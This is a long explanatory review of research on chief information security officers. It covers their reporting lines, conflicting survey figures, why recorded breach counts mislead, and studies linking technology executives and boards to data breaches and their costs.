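# What Research on Chief Information Security Officers Shows About New Executive Risk Roles

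## What does a chief information security officer do, and how could anyone tell whether the post works?

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the senior employee responsible for protecting an organisation's information and computer systems. Titles vary (chief security officer, head of security, vice president of security), but most researchers count them all as CISOs. Citicorp, the American bank, usually gets credit for appointing the first, Steve Katz, whom it hired in the mid-1990s after intruders broke into its cash-transfer system. The post is now common in large companies. According to Cybersecurity Ventures' *2026 CISO Report* (2026), about 35,000 people hold it worldwide, and every company in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue, had a CISO by 2021, up from 70% in 2018. Sophos, which sells security services, co-produced that estimate, so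 it deserves some caution.

It is harder to tell whether the post works. Companies appoint CISOs largely to prevent data breaches, in which confidential data reach people who have no right to them, so the obvious test is whether companies with a CISO have fewer or less costly breaches. Few researchers have managed to run that test directly. Many have studied technology executives in general, or have measured profits, patents or share prices instead of breaches, so their results bear on CISOs only indirectly. The answer also matters for other risk officers, including chief risk officers at banks and the officers AI companies have begun to appoint to take responsibility for the risks of their models. The AI officers have the same awkward combination of broad duties and uncertain power as CISOs, and there is almost no record of their work to study.

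### The job and its neighbours

Information security began as a speciality inside IT departments. *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025), by IANS, an advisory firm for security leaders, describes how the post usually develops from there. A few people in IT operations specialise in security and become a group with a manager, whom the company then promotes to CISO under the chief information officer (CIO), the executive who runs its information technology. Some companies later move the CISO alongside the CIO, reporting to the head of finance, the head of operations or the chief risk officer. A few, mostly those that see security as critical to their success, have the CISO report directly to the chief executive.

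The textbook aim of a chief information security officer (CISO) is to keep information confidential, accurate and available to the people who need it. A widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides the work into identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. A 2024 revision added governance. The *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026), from the recruiting firm Hitch Partners, found that the average North American CISO directly oversees twelve functions. Incident response is overseen by 93% of CISOs, and privacy, compliance and supplier risk by between 82% and 85% each. Between 18% and 30% oversee newer areas such as AI ethics and fraud.

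A CISO also has to persuade. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, a doctoral dissertation at Temple University, argues that CISOs in senior management set security strategy and teach their colleagues about the risks of what those colleagues want to do. Gao quotes Marene Allison, then CISO of Johnson & Johnson. If the business wanted to enter a particular country, she would explain that its data there would not be private and what protection the plan would need, but she would not forbid the move. Jason Callahan, another CISO in Gao's account, introduced a wireless network after joining a financial institution that had none because auditors disapproved and nobody had found time to secure one.

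Allison's example shows where a CISO's power usually stops. IANS advises CISOs to state a risk clearly and take a position on it, but to let business leaders decide whether to accept, reduce or transfer it. A breach can therefore result from a risk that the CISO pointed out and someone else accepted, so it is a poor measure of the CISO's performance.

The CIO's job is the closest to the CISO's, and the CISO often reports to the CIO. The CIO's department runs the systems that the CISO wants to patch, sometimes by taking them offline, while the company rewards the CIO for availability, savings and new features. In CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, compared this to a fire marshal reporting to someone whose bonus depends on cutting sprinklers. IANS still sees a practical advantage in the arrangement, because IT departments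 routinely handle large budgets and have the staff to manage them, which a legal department may not. Companies may also treat CISOs and other technology executives as substitutes. In Gao's data, other things equal, a company was about 22 percentage points less likely to have a CISO among its senior managers in quarters when it had a CIO, a chief technology officer (CTO) or a chief digital officer.

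Above the CISO, the chief executive and the board decide how much risk the company will accept and how much it will spend to reduce it. Since the end of 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports who manages cybersecurity risk and how the board oversees it. For *Cybersecurity Overview* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn read the disclosures of 97 companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Two-thirds of them give a board committee the main responsibility for oversight, and where a committee has a role, it is most often the audit committee (78%). Hitch Partners found that 63% of CISOs at public companies and 39% at private ones report to the board every quarter. According to AlbanyCEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), 95% of CISOs brief their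 boards regularly, but these briefings mainly cover the current state of risk and the progress of projects, with much less discussion of strategy.

The CISO designs and runs a company's security controls. Internal audit, a department that reports to the board independently of the managers it checks, tests whether those controls work, for example by looking for former employees whose accounts are still active. A CISO who also did the auditing would be judging their own work. The same audit committee commonly hears from the CISO and the internal auditors, so directors can compare the CISO's account with one from people who have no stake in the controls.

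### Presence, reporting line, authority and budget

Researchers who ask whether the post works have four features to test, and each is harder to pin down than it looks.

Presence is whether a company has a CISO at all, which depends on how the researcher defines the post. Gao counts a CISO only if the person belongs to the top management team, the senior executives who decide company policy together, and includes only vice presidents and above in that team. By that rule, only 8% of Gao's observations have a CISO, where each observation is one company in one quarter between 2008 and 2020. Gibson Dunn found that 78% of its 97 companies name a CISO among the managers responsible for cybersecurity. Both figures can be right because the companies, years and definitions differ, but a study that uses one definition tells us little about CISOs under the other.

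The reporting line is the person or body that the officer answers to and that sets the officer's goals, pay and budget. Many CISOs also have an informal line to someone else, which companies call a "dotted line", and a study that records only the formal boss will miss it.

Authority is what the officer can do without asking permission, such as delaying a product launch or taking a matter straight to the board. Nobody publishes a list of such powers, so researchers usually use job title, pay or membership of the top team as proxies. In IT Brew's *IANS: Executive-level CISOs keep rising*, Nick Kakolowski, who directs CISO research at IANS, used the example of an acquisition to show how authority differs by rank. A director-level CISO typically inherits the new division after the deal and has to secure it, while an executive-level CISO is present while the deal is being discussed, when a security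 problem can still change the price.

A security budget covers money and staff. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a survey of more than 550 CISOs in the United States and Canada found that security budgets grew 4% in 2025, the lowest rate in five years, while staff grew 7%, down from 12%. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) describes little change since. Budgets also have to be judged against the size of the job, which is growing. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026), which announces the annual survey by IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, reports that 52% of CISOs say their duties are no longer fully manageable.

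These features tend to occur together. In the same survey, CISOs with executive titles were twice as likely as those at vice-president level, and three times as likely as directors, to report to a business leader outside IT (Sweeney, *Majority of CISOs now hold executive level titles IANS reports*). When a study finds a benefit from reporting to the chief executive, that benefit may come from seniority or from working at a company that takes security seriously.

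### How senior CISOs are, and who their bosses are

Recent evidence suggests that CISOs are becoming more senior. IANS and Artico surveyed 662 CISOs between April and November 2025 and found that 46% hold executive titles, with the rest split evenly between vice presidents and directors. At large companies, the executive share rose from 33% in 2023 to 47% in 2025.

Sources disagree badly about whom CISOs report to. A much-repeated claim is that the share reporting to a CIO or CTO fell from 54% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. EMA's *The CISO Has Left the Building* (2026) presents this as the simplest evidence that security has left the IT department. The figures match two editions of a survey by the recruiter Heidrick & Struggles. The later edition, *2025 Global Chief Information Security Officer Compensation Survey* (2026), also found that 42% reported to the chief executive. The edition between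 them, Aiello, McGinnis and colleagues' *2024 Global Chief Information Security Officer Organization and Compensation Survey* (2024), put that share at 14%. Another way to study reporting lines is to read companies' SEC filings, as a contributor did for CSO Online's *Cybersecurity trends in SEC filings* (2026).

| Source | Sample | Under a technology executive | Under the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
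| Heidrick & Struggles | 371 security chiefs worldwide, summer 2025 | 30% | 42% |
| Aiello and colleagues | 416 security chiefs worldwide, summer 2024 | 48% | 14% |
| CSO Online, citing IANS and Artico | 662 CISOs, United States and Canada, April to November 2025 | 64% | 11% |
| Hitch Partners | More than 625 security leaders, 93% in North America, late 2025 to early 2026 | 52% | 16% |
| CSO Online, from SEC filings | Top 200 companies in the S&P index, 2025 | About 48 companies under a CIO | Some, with no clear second place after the CIO |

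The Heidrick & Struggles figure of 42% is an outlier. In the survey's earlier editions, the share of security chiefs reporting to the chief executive fell from 11% in 2021 to 8% and then 5%, according to CIO Dive. The later rise to 14% and then 42% looks more like a change in who answered than like thousands of companies changing their reporting lines. Geography alone could shift the figure a long way, since in 2024 the share was 35% among respondents in Hong Kong and Singapore and 9% among those in the United States. The 2023 figure of 54% came from only 243 people.

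Reporting lines also vary with company size. Hitch Partners found that 32% of CISOs report to the chief executive at companies with fewer than 500 employees, compared with 3% at companies with more than 10,000. Pay is a rough check on which CISOs each survey reaches. Aiello and colleagues put average pay for American respondents at $1.65 million for 2023, Hitch Partners reports a North American average of $750,000, and *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) gives a US median of $397,000 for 2026. A few very large packages can raise an average but barely affect a median, and the years differ, but gaps this wide suggest that the recruiters are surveying different populations. For North America, the safest reading is that between half and two-thirds of CISOs still work under a technology executive.

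The filings are the closest thing to an official record, though they are vague. Of the 200 companies, 142 named a CISO as the person responsible for cybersecurity, but more than 50 did not make clear whom that person reports to. Among the rest, that person reports to the CIO at about a third. The contributor used two AI models to extract the answers and had one of them settle disagreements. That step changed 10% to 30% of entries, depending on the question, so the counts are approximate.

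Wording can distort survey findings as much as sampling can. Splunk (2025), a security software company, announced that 82% of CISOs in its survey "interact directly" with the chief executive. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of CISOs now report to CEOs, showing their rising influence* describes the same 82% as reporting directly to the chief executive, up from 47% in 2023. A CISO can interact directly with the chief executive while reporting to someone else.

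### Why breach counts mislead

Breach frequency is how often data are exposed, and breach severity is how much harm or cost each exposure causes, but measuring either depends on somebody noticing the exposures.

A company that suffers 10 intrusions a year and detects 40% of them records 4. If a new CISO cut intrusions to 8 and raised detection to 75%, the company would record 6. Total intrusions would have fallen by a fifth and undetected ones from 6 to 2, but recorded intrusions would have risen by half. An outsider who saw only the record would conclude that the CISO had made things worse.

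This is the detection effect, a rise in recorded incidents that comes from finding and reporting more of them rather than having more. Recorded incidents equal true incidents multiplied by the detection rate, so the record improves only if intrusions fall by a larger factor than detection rises. Here detection nearly doubles, so the CISO would have to bring intrusions below 5.3 a year (4 divided by 0.75) before the record improved. Conversely, a company can quickly improve its record by dismissing the people who watch its networks, because it then detects fewer intrusions.

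A detected breach enters a researcher's database only if the company or someone else discloses it. Gao took breach data from Audit Analytics, which compiles major breaches from SEC filings, press releases and government documents. Companies have room for judgement in what they file. Gibson Dunn found that 40% of the companies in its sample reported no material effects in wording that closely followed the SEC's rule, and just over half of those added that they were "not aware" of any or did not believe there were any. CSO Online's contributor found the same reassurance throughout the filings of the 200 large companies, and thought it odd given that the hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon had repeatedly compromised telecommunications companies.

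Breach severity is also hard to interpret. A better security team finds small intrusions that used to pass unnoticed, which lowers the average cost of a recorded breach even if large breaches cost as much as ever. The team may make a real gain by catching large intrusions earlier, when they are cheaper to contain, but the average cost alone doesn't show which of these happened. Large breaches are also rare, so any CISO, good or poor, may go years without one or have one in the first month.

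### Which came first, the breach or the officer

A study might find more breaches at companies with a CISO than at companies without one. The detection effect could explain this, but so could reverse causation, in which a breach leads a company to appoint a CISO. Citicorp's hiring of Katz fits that description, and Gao found something close to it across many companies.

Gao followed 1,592 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies of all sizes, and asked what predicts the presence of a CISO in the top management team. One predictor was the average number of breaches that quarter among companies in the same industry (coefficient 0.342, standard error 0.167). One extra breach for every hundred industry peers goes with a rise of about a third of a percentage point in the chance that a company has a CISO in its top team. If peers' breaches had no relation to appointments,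 an estimate this far from zero would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty (p below 0.05). The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.015 to 0.67. Gao also found a weaker sign of imitation, with companies somewhat more likely to have such a CISO when their peers did (0.190, p below 0.1).

Gao's result concerns breaches at other companies, so it does not directly test whether a company's own breach leads it to appoint a CISO. It still makes simple comparisons between companies with and without CISOs unreliable. Gao argues, in part, that companies in the same industry run similar systems, so attackers can reuse methods that worked on one against another. If that is right, the wave of attacks that frightens a company into appointing a CISO also raises its own risk of a breach. CISOs will then be more common at companies that face more risk.

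### What the statistical methods can and cannot show

Researchers have ways of dealing with parts of this problem, though none of them repairs a breach count that rises with detection.

Logistic regression suits outcomes that either happen or do not, such as a breach in a given year. The researcher estimates how the odds of a breach change with a feature, such as having a CISO, among companies that are alike in other measured respects, such as size and industry. Suppose the odds ratio is 0.5. A company with a 10% chance of a breach has odds of 1 to 9, and halving them gives 1 to 18, a chance of about 5%. For a company with a 50% chance, the same ratio gives 33%, so an odds ratio of 0.5 does not always mean half the risk. The method does not adjust for differences the researcher did not measure. If companies with careful managers both appoint CISOs and avoid breaches, the CISO's estimated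 effect will include the effect of the managers' care. The regression alone also cannot show whether the appointment or the breach came first.

A firm fixed effect removes some of that trouble by comparing each company with itself at other times. Anything about the company that stays the same, such as a cautious culture or a line of business that attracts thieves, drops out of the comparison. Gao's estimates use this method in a linear model, with a similar adjustment for each quarter to remove changes common to all companies. A company that had a CISO throughout the period provides no before-and-after comparison, so the estimate relies on companies that gained or lost one. The method also cannot separate the effect of a CISO from other changes made at the same time, as when a new chief executive both hires a CISO and replaces the old computers. The detection effect remains too, since the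 company in the example above still goes from 4 recorded incidents to 6 when compared with itself before and after the appointment.

An instrumental variable makes companies more likely to appoint a CISO but affects the outcome only through that appointment. A law requiring banks above a certain size to appoint one might qualify, if nothing else changed at that size. The researcher then uses only the variation in appointments that the instrument produced, which in principle removes both reverse causation and the influence of unmeasured traits. The method depends on the instrument having no other effect on the outcome, which no statistical test can establish.

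Gao's dissertation used peers' CISOs and peers' breaches as instruments to estimate whether having a CISO in the top team raises a company's patenting. The ordinary estimate was 0.080, or roughly 8% more patents. The instrumented estimate was 4.842, about sixty times as large. Because the outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of patents, that figure implies multiplying that quantity by more than a hundred, which is not believable. Yet the instruments passed the standard checks, which test whether they predict appointments strongly enough and whether the two give compatible answers. Two instruments could give compatible answers that are both wrong. A breach at a competitor may lead a company to replace its old systems as well as hire a CISO. Peers' breaches would be an even worse instrument in a study of breaches, since an attack on one company can be the first of a series that reaches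 its peers.

Event studies in finance measure how a company's share price responds to news. The researcher predicts the day's return from the movement of the whole market and attributes the difference to the news. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's movement would predict a fall of 1%, the remaining 2% is attributed to the news. Chatterjee and colleagues, in a 2001 study that Gao cites, looked at announcements of new CIO posts and found share price gains in industries that information technology was transforming. The study measured what investors expected of CIOs, not whether an appointment prevents breaches, and other news that day may also have moved share prices.

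Economists also use the term "event study" for a different design that is more useful here. They align companies by the date each appointed a CISO, then plot breaches in the quarters before and after, compared with companies that made no appointment. If breaches were already rising before the CISO arrived, they probably prompted the appointment. If the count jumps just afterwards and later falls, the CISO may have improved detection first and protection later.

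## Do companies with a senior security or technology executive suffer fewer or cheaper breaches?

Most of the relevant studies count technology executives of any kind, without separating out CISOs. Researchers have linked breaches to CIOs, chief executives with computing degrees and boards with technology committees. Nobody appears to have published a finished comparison of breaches at companies with and without a CISO, even in 2024 to 2026. *What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), a review of academic and trade literature, calls research on the role nascent.

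Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, have begun a study that comes close to testing this question directly. They are using SEC filings to identify whom each CISO reports to, how capable the CISO is and how well the company can respond to incidents, and they plan to link these to what happened after breaches. They have published the design but no results. The study concerns the CISO's independence and ability rather than whether having a CISO helps at all.

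Gao measured CISOs directly but studied patents instead of breaches. The journal version, *Chief Information Security Officers on Top Management Teams* (2025), offers three explanations for the extra patents, including that CISOs remove preventable security risks that would otherwise hold projects back. If that is right, breaches should fall too, but patent counts cannot confirm it. Gao also found no rise in patents at companies whose only security manager worked in middle management (coefficient −0.016, indistinguishable from zero), so rank may matter, at least for innovation.

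### A technology executive in the top team

The best-known breach study is Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang's *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* (2013). They found that companies with an IT executive in the top management team were less likely to suffer a breach between 2003 and 2008, as were companies that paid such executives higher salaries.

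Kwon (2010) gives an earlier account of the study in *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University. Kwon searched news services for reports of breaches, excluded those at public bodies, hospitals and universities, and kept 577 incidents at businesses, 232 of them at companies in the S&P 1500. Kwon counted a company as having a technology executive if a CIO, chief security officer or CISO appeared in ExecuComp, a database that covers the top five to nine executives at each company. Only 283 of 1,462 companies had one. A company whose CISO was too junior to appear in ExecuComp went into the comparison group, so the study tests the seniority of technology executives more than the existence of a security chief.

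Kwon recorded whether the executive was present in the year before the breach, which removes the simplest form of reverse causation, where a company hires the executive because it was breached. Karanja (2017), in *The role of the chief information security officer*, found that some American companies breached between 2009 and 2015 hired a CISO afterwards.

*Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status*, a poster by Kwon, Rees and Wang that preceded the dissertation, reported a logistic coefficient of −0.366, with a standard error of 0.215. This corresponds to an odds ratio of e to the power −0.366, or 0.69. Companies with a technology executive in the top team therefore had about 31% lower odds of a breach than companies without one that had similar profits and were in industries that use IT equally heavily. For a company with a 16% chance of a breach, roughly the sample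 average, 31% lower odds means a chance of just under 12%.

The coefficient is 1.70 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided p = 0.089). The 95% interval runs from 54% lower odds to 6% higher odds. The poster marks the coefficient with two asterisks, while the dissertation, which rounds it to −0.37, uses one. In the dissertation, two asterisks mean significance at the 5% level and one means 10%, so one is correct for a two-sided test. Two would fit a one-sided test (p of about 0.044), which ignores the possibility that breaches rise. A one-sided test is hard to defend here because an executive who improves detection could easily raise the number of recorded breaches.

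Kwon's other result is firmer. Companies with a technology executive in the top team had 52% lower odds of a reported weakness in their IT controls (coefficient −0.73, standard error 0.32, p about 0.02). American listed companies must assess their internal controls every year, and their external auditors review the assessment, so this measure depends less on a company's own skill at noticing intruders. But the requirement covers controls over financial reporting, such as who can alter the accounts, and those are only part of what keeps attackers out.

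### Chief executives and finance chiefs who know IT

Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, asked whether companies have fewer reported breaches when their top executives understand technology. They counted executives as IT experts if they had a degree in computer science, electrical engineering or information systems, or had held an IT job. Their sample covered 9,633 company-years (one company in one year) from the S&P 1500 between 2005 and 2013, with 127 reported breaches.

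They expected more breaches to come to light at companies with a chief executive who knows IT or a board technology committee, because either should improve monitoring. They expected fewer breaches to happen where the chief financial officer (CFO) knows IT, because that should tighten everyday controls. The estimates matched these predictions.

| | Share of company-years with a breach | Share of company-years without | Breaches this represents | Coefficient (p-value) | Odds of a reported breach |
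|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive with IT expertise | 9.4% | 7.0% | 12 | +0.529 (0.060) | 70% higher |
| Board technology committee | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5 | +1.056 (0.006) | 2.9 times as high |
| CFO with IT expertise | 3.1% | 5.8% | 4 | −0.766 (0.072) | 54% lower |
| CIO | 15.0% | 12.2% | 19 | −0.03 to +0.02 (above 0.9) | No difference |

The breach counts are very small. If three of the 12 breaches at companies with IT-expert chief executives had happened elsewhere, those companies would have had no more than their proportional share. Before adjustment for size and other traits, chance could account for all four differences in the table.

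Haislip and colleagues attribute the higher count of reported breaches under IT-expert chief executives to better detection, and the lower count under IT-expert CFOs to better prevention. Both explanations are plausible, but reported breaches cannot confirm either. A company that picks a computer scientist as chief executive probably depends more on its systems, holds more data and attracts more attackers. A low count under an IT-expert CFO could mean good controls or few disclosures. The researchers concede that companies with such chief executives or committees may be breached more, and they ask for later studies designed to test causation.

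The researchers tried to correct for selection with a two-stage method devised by the economist James Heckman. It first predicts which companies have IT-expert leaders, partly from traits assumed to be unrelated to breaches, and then adjusts the breach estimates accordingly. The results barely changed, but the correction is reliable only if that assumption holds. The traits include being a high-technology business, which is a plausible reason to be attacked, as well as volatile earnings and a low-cost strategy. Breached and unbreached companies differed significantly on the last two in the researchers' raw comparison, though company size may explain those differences.

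No company with both a technology committee and an IT-expert chief executive (15 company-years) or CFO (25 company-years) reported a breach. The researchers took this as some evidence that the combination prevents breaches, but the evidence is weak. Breaches occurred in only 1.3% of company-years, so 40 ordinary company-years would include no breaches nearly 60% of the time.

Company size matters more than the presence of any of these executives. Breached companies typically had about six and a half times the assets of the others, and in the adjusted model doubling a company's assets raised its odds of a breach by two-thirds. Kwon's dissertation adjusted for profitability and for the industry's use of IT but not for size. If companies with a technology executive in the top team had 39% fewer assets than the rest, that difference alone could account for all of Kwon's 31% reduction. A gap that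 large is quite possible, because in a very large company the heads of divisions may fill the handful of top places that ExecuComp records, leaving the CIO off the list.

### Why the later study found the opposite

The same three researchers later extended their sample to 2017, and their main result for chief executives changed sign. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (2021) links IT expertise in a chief executive to fewer breaches. It still finds fewer breaches at companies whose CFO has IT expertise, particularly breaches that involve employees' data or that outsiders cause. Having a CIO in the top team, which made no difference in the earlier version, is now associated with fewer breaches of every type examined.

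The small number of cases may be enough to explain this, because an estimate that depended on about three extra breaches could easily reverse with four more years of data.

The way breaches come to light may also have changed. If more became public because stolen data turned up for sale or because the law forced disclosure, a company's own ability to detect breaches would have mattered less to whether they were recorded. Its chief executive's expertise would then have affected the record mainly by preventing breaches. On this account, expertise was associated with more recorded breaches in the early data because it helped companies detect them, and the association faded as outsiders discovered more of them. This explanation is coherent, but testing it would require a record of who discovered each breach.

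A third possibility is that the researchers changed their method, such as their definitions or adjustments, before the journal published the final version. The conference paper was still unsettled, because its introduction describes 265 breached companies matched with 265 others while its main tables use all 9,633 company-years. The 2021 article deserves more weight because it covers more years and its results also hold in a matched sample. However, it measures reported breaches, so the detection effect still applies.

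Differences in company size may explain some of the conflicting findings. Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied the Fortune 500 from 2009 to 2018. They found that a chief executive's IT experience lowered the likelihood of a breach at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones, as did having directors who also sat on the boards of technology companies. The two effects reinforced each other. Even the smaller companies in this study were among the 500 largest in the country, whereas the S&P 1500 includes many that are far smaller. An IT-literate chief executive may need a big company's money and staff to use that knowledge to prevent breaches, and an average over companies of every size would obscure that effect.

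Research on CIOs is just as divided. The cybersecurity company ISTARI summarises an academic study in which companies that publicly disclosed a CIO were more likely to be breached. Among those companies, breaches were less likely if the CIO had worked in technology before, had spent longer in the post or sat on another company's board, and more likely if the CIO had spent a long time at the company in other jobs. The higher breach rate at companies that disclosed a CIO does not mean that CIOs cause breaches, because companies that name a CIO in public documents are likely to rely heavily on technology, and some may name one to reassure investors after an attack.

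Comparisons among companies that all have a CIO are more informative. Companies tend to have fewer breaches when the CIO has experience in the field, and more when the CIO has served for a long time elsewhere in the company. If the same holds for CISOs, appointing a trusted insider with no security background would be a poor way to fill the post, though ISTARI warns against generalising from the study.

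These studies also define "having a CIO" differently. Kwon required the executive to appear in a database of top executives, Haislip and colleagues' later article required the CIO to belong to the top team, and the study of CIO characteristics required the company to disclose the post. A company could easily meet one of these tests and fail the other two.

### Boards and technology committees

Boards have added technology committees quickly. Haislip and colleagues cite counts by the recruiter Spencer Stuart showing that no S&P 500 company had one in 2000 and 9% did by 2015. Their conference paper linked the committees to nearly three times the odds of a reported breach. This is the paper's strongest statistical result, but it rests on five breaches. Because the researchers measured the committee and the breach in the same year, a board that set up a committee in June in response to a March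 breach could count as one whose committee failed to prevent it.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a draft paper on directors' education, uses a much larger sample of 22,106 company-years at 3,811 American companies from 2010 to 2021, with 428 cyberattacks. A higher proportion of directors with an IT-related degree is associated with fewer phishing attacks, in which criminals trick staff into giving up passwords or other secrets. It is also associated with fewer incidents of unauthorised access and of misconfiguration, where a system has been set up insecurely. The draft's explanation is that these directors improve awareness and training, which help most against human error. The proportion has no significant link with malicious software or, more importantly, with the total number of breaches.

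The significant results may be due in large part to how few directors have IT degrees, on average only 0.1% of those in the sample. With nine or ten directors to a board, about one company-year in a hundred includes such a director, or roughly 200 in total. At the sample's average rates, those 200 company-years would have fewer than one phishing attack, fewer than one misconfiguration and fewer than one case of unauthorised access. Having none would be unsurprising, but it would still produce a negative coefficient in the regression. The estimates also imply very large effects, with one additional IT graduate on a board of ten cutting phishing incidents by 60% and unauthorised access by 75%.

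The draft also uses an instrumental variable that combines state breach-disclosure laws with the number of IT-educated directors in the state. This method assumes that the laws affect breaches only by making such directors easier to appoint. But the laws also change how many breaches companies report, so the instrument affects the outcome directly.

Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Exploring the Association between Board Structure and Information Security Breaches*, examined S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2009. Breaches were less likely at companies with larger boards and with older and longer-serving directors. They were more likely where more of the directors were independent, meaning that they neither worked for the company nor had close ties to it. This last result is unexpected, because independent directors are supposed to be better monitors. Insiders could be better judges of the company's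 security because they know more about its systems. Independent directors may also press managers to disclose breaches that insiders would keep quiet.

Hsu and Wang's later paper, *Too Busy to Monitor?*, examines whether directors have time for the job. It treats two companies as connected if they share a director. A company scores high if its directors sit on many other boards, and higher still if those boards are well connected. Companies with higher scores had more reported incidents, and the link was stronger for independent directors. Hsu and Wang attribute this to directors lacking the time to learn how a particular company protects its data.

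Company prominence could also explain this pattern. Well-connected directors tend to sit on the boards of famous companies, which attract both attackers and reporters, and Hsu and Wang counted only incidents that appeared in the news. They adjusted for the number of employees, but that only partly captures prominence. Their result also fits poorly with that of Li and colleagues, who found that shared directors helped large companies when the other board belonged to a technology company. The knowledge a director gains on another board may matter more than the time spent on it.

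### Whether breaches cost less

A CISO might do more good after a breach than before it, by finding the intruder sooner and coordinating the response. The evidence most often cited for this comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that surveys companies about privacy and security. In 2010, eWeek's *Data Breaches Less Costly with Strong CISO* reported the institute's finding that breaches in the previous year cost less at companies with a strong CISO. The average American breach cost $6.75 million, or $204 for each compromised record. Larry Ponemon, the institute's chairman, attributed the saving to accountability, because without one person in charge, each department handles data in its own way.

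The comparison is between breaches that the CISO managed and breaches that someone else managed. According to eWeek, the CISO managed 40% of the American breaches and 36% of the German ones. Some of the other companies may have had a CISO who did not manage the breach, so the comparison does not show what a company gains by creating the post.

Cost per record is also a misleading measure. Much of the cost of a breach, such as lawyers and investigators, varies little with its size. Suppose a response costs $2 million plus $100 for each record. A breach of 10,000 records then costs $300 a record, and a breach of 50,000 costs $140. If CISOs run the response mainly at big companies with big breaches, the cost per record will be lower at companies where a CISO runs the response, even if CISOs save no money.

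PGP, which commissioned the study, also had an interest in the answer, because it sold encryption software and CISOs were its natural customers. Ponemon recruits breached organisations that are willing to take part, so its sample is not random, and it estimates their costs from interviews. IBM, which now publishes the annual study, put the global average cost of a breach at $4.88 million in 2024, up 10% in a year. That figure covers many countries, so comparing it with the American average for 2009 would not show a trend.

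Share prices give a separate estimate of what breaches cost. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) reviews several event studies. Johnson, Kang and Lawson found that American listed companies lost about 0.37% of their value on average, after adjusting for market movements, with larger losses after payment card fraud. Other researchers found a significant fall only when intruders had reached confidential data. Lending, Minnick and Schorno followed companies for a year and found a shortfall of 3.5%. For a company worth $10 billion, the two averages come to $37 million and $350 million. The longer window can capture lost customers and lawsuits, but it also captures the companies' other problems that year.

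None of these figures compares companies with a CISO to companies without one. The closest evidence is about board committees. According to *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that share prices fell less after a breach at companies with a technology committee, and Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found the same for risk committees. Both results measure investors' confidence in the company's response, which may not be justified.

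*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* also reports lower breach severity, in both records lost and money spent, at companies with more IT-educated directors. But it sets both measures to zero for companies with no breach in a given year, so the result mixes how often breaches happen with how severe they are. Comparing only breached companies would separate the two, but the sample has so few IT-educated directors that there would be almost nothing to compare.

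### What a direct test would need

Researchers now have better data in the cybersecurity disclosures that the SEC has required since the end of 2023. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (Haapamäki and Sihvonen, 2026) analysed 3,440 of the earliest ones. Their length, repetitiveness and detail depended mainly on company size, and also on factors such as financial performance and auditor quality. A history of cyber incidents made no difference. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that a company may be deliberately vague to avoid revealing its defences to attackers. A researcher who looks for CISOs in these filings will therefore partly measure how much each company chooses to write.

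The filings also began late for comparing companies with and without a CISO. Cybersecurity Ventures estimates that every Fortune 500 company had one by 2021, which would leave no companies of that size without a CISO. Researchers would have to use smaller companies, or earlier years for which they must identify CISOs through professional profiles, as Gao did using the BoardEx database and LinkedIn.

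Such a study would also need to be very large. At the 1.3% breach rate in Haislip and colleagues' conference data, a simple comparison would need roughly 11,000 company-years with a CISO, and as many without, for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction as large as Kwon's 31%. Each group would equal more than seven years of data on the whole S&P 1500.

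## Does it matter whom the security chief reports to?

Research on reporting lines has an advantage over the breach studies because much of it concerns CISOs themselves, not technology executives in general. Its weakness is the outcomes it measures. Researchers have studied how the CISO's reporting line relates to dealings with auditors, operating income and survey respondents' own estimates of their losses, but not yet how it relates to an independent record of breaches. The best of this work suggests that companies find more of their own weaknesses when the CISO reports outside the IT department, but nobody has shown that they then have fewer breaches.

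### The case for independence from the CIO

Companies reward CIOs for new features and uptime, so a CISO who reports to the CIO has to ask for money and delays that make those targets harder to meet. According to a contributor to Security Magazine, the CIO has the final word on both the technology and security budgets and often gives more money to large technology projects. The consulting firm Protiviti (2021) lists protecting the security budget from IT among the benefits of having the CISO report to someone other than the CIO.

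Survey answers give this argument some support. *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs*, from the analyst firm Forrester, compares security decision-makers by where their security chief reported. Among those whose chief reported into IT, 34% said that someone above them challenged their budgets, compared with 25% of those whose chief reported to the chief executive or the board. Most respondents in both groups said that funding came easily (75% and 83%, respectively).

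The CIO and the CISO can also disagree about how much data the company should hold. *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, an Infosecurity Magazine article by a breach investigator, argues that a good CIO wants to collect as much valuable data as possible, while a good CISO wants to hold no more than the company can afford to secure. If the CISO works for the CIO, the CIO decides which rules apply. When a breached company will not explain what happened, the investigator looks first at the reporting line. But the reporting line is weak evidence of what caused a breach. By the investigator's own figure, more than 30% of security staff report up to a CIO, so many breached companies would have this arrangement even if it did no harm.

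Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, raise the concern that a CISO may hesitate to report security flaws that reflect badly on the CIO. The chief executive may then never learn of the flaws, and so be unable to step in as they could in an open dispute over money or data.

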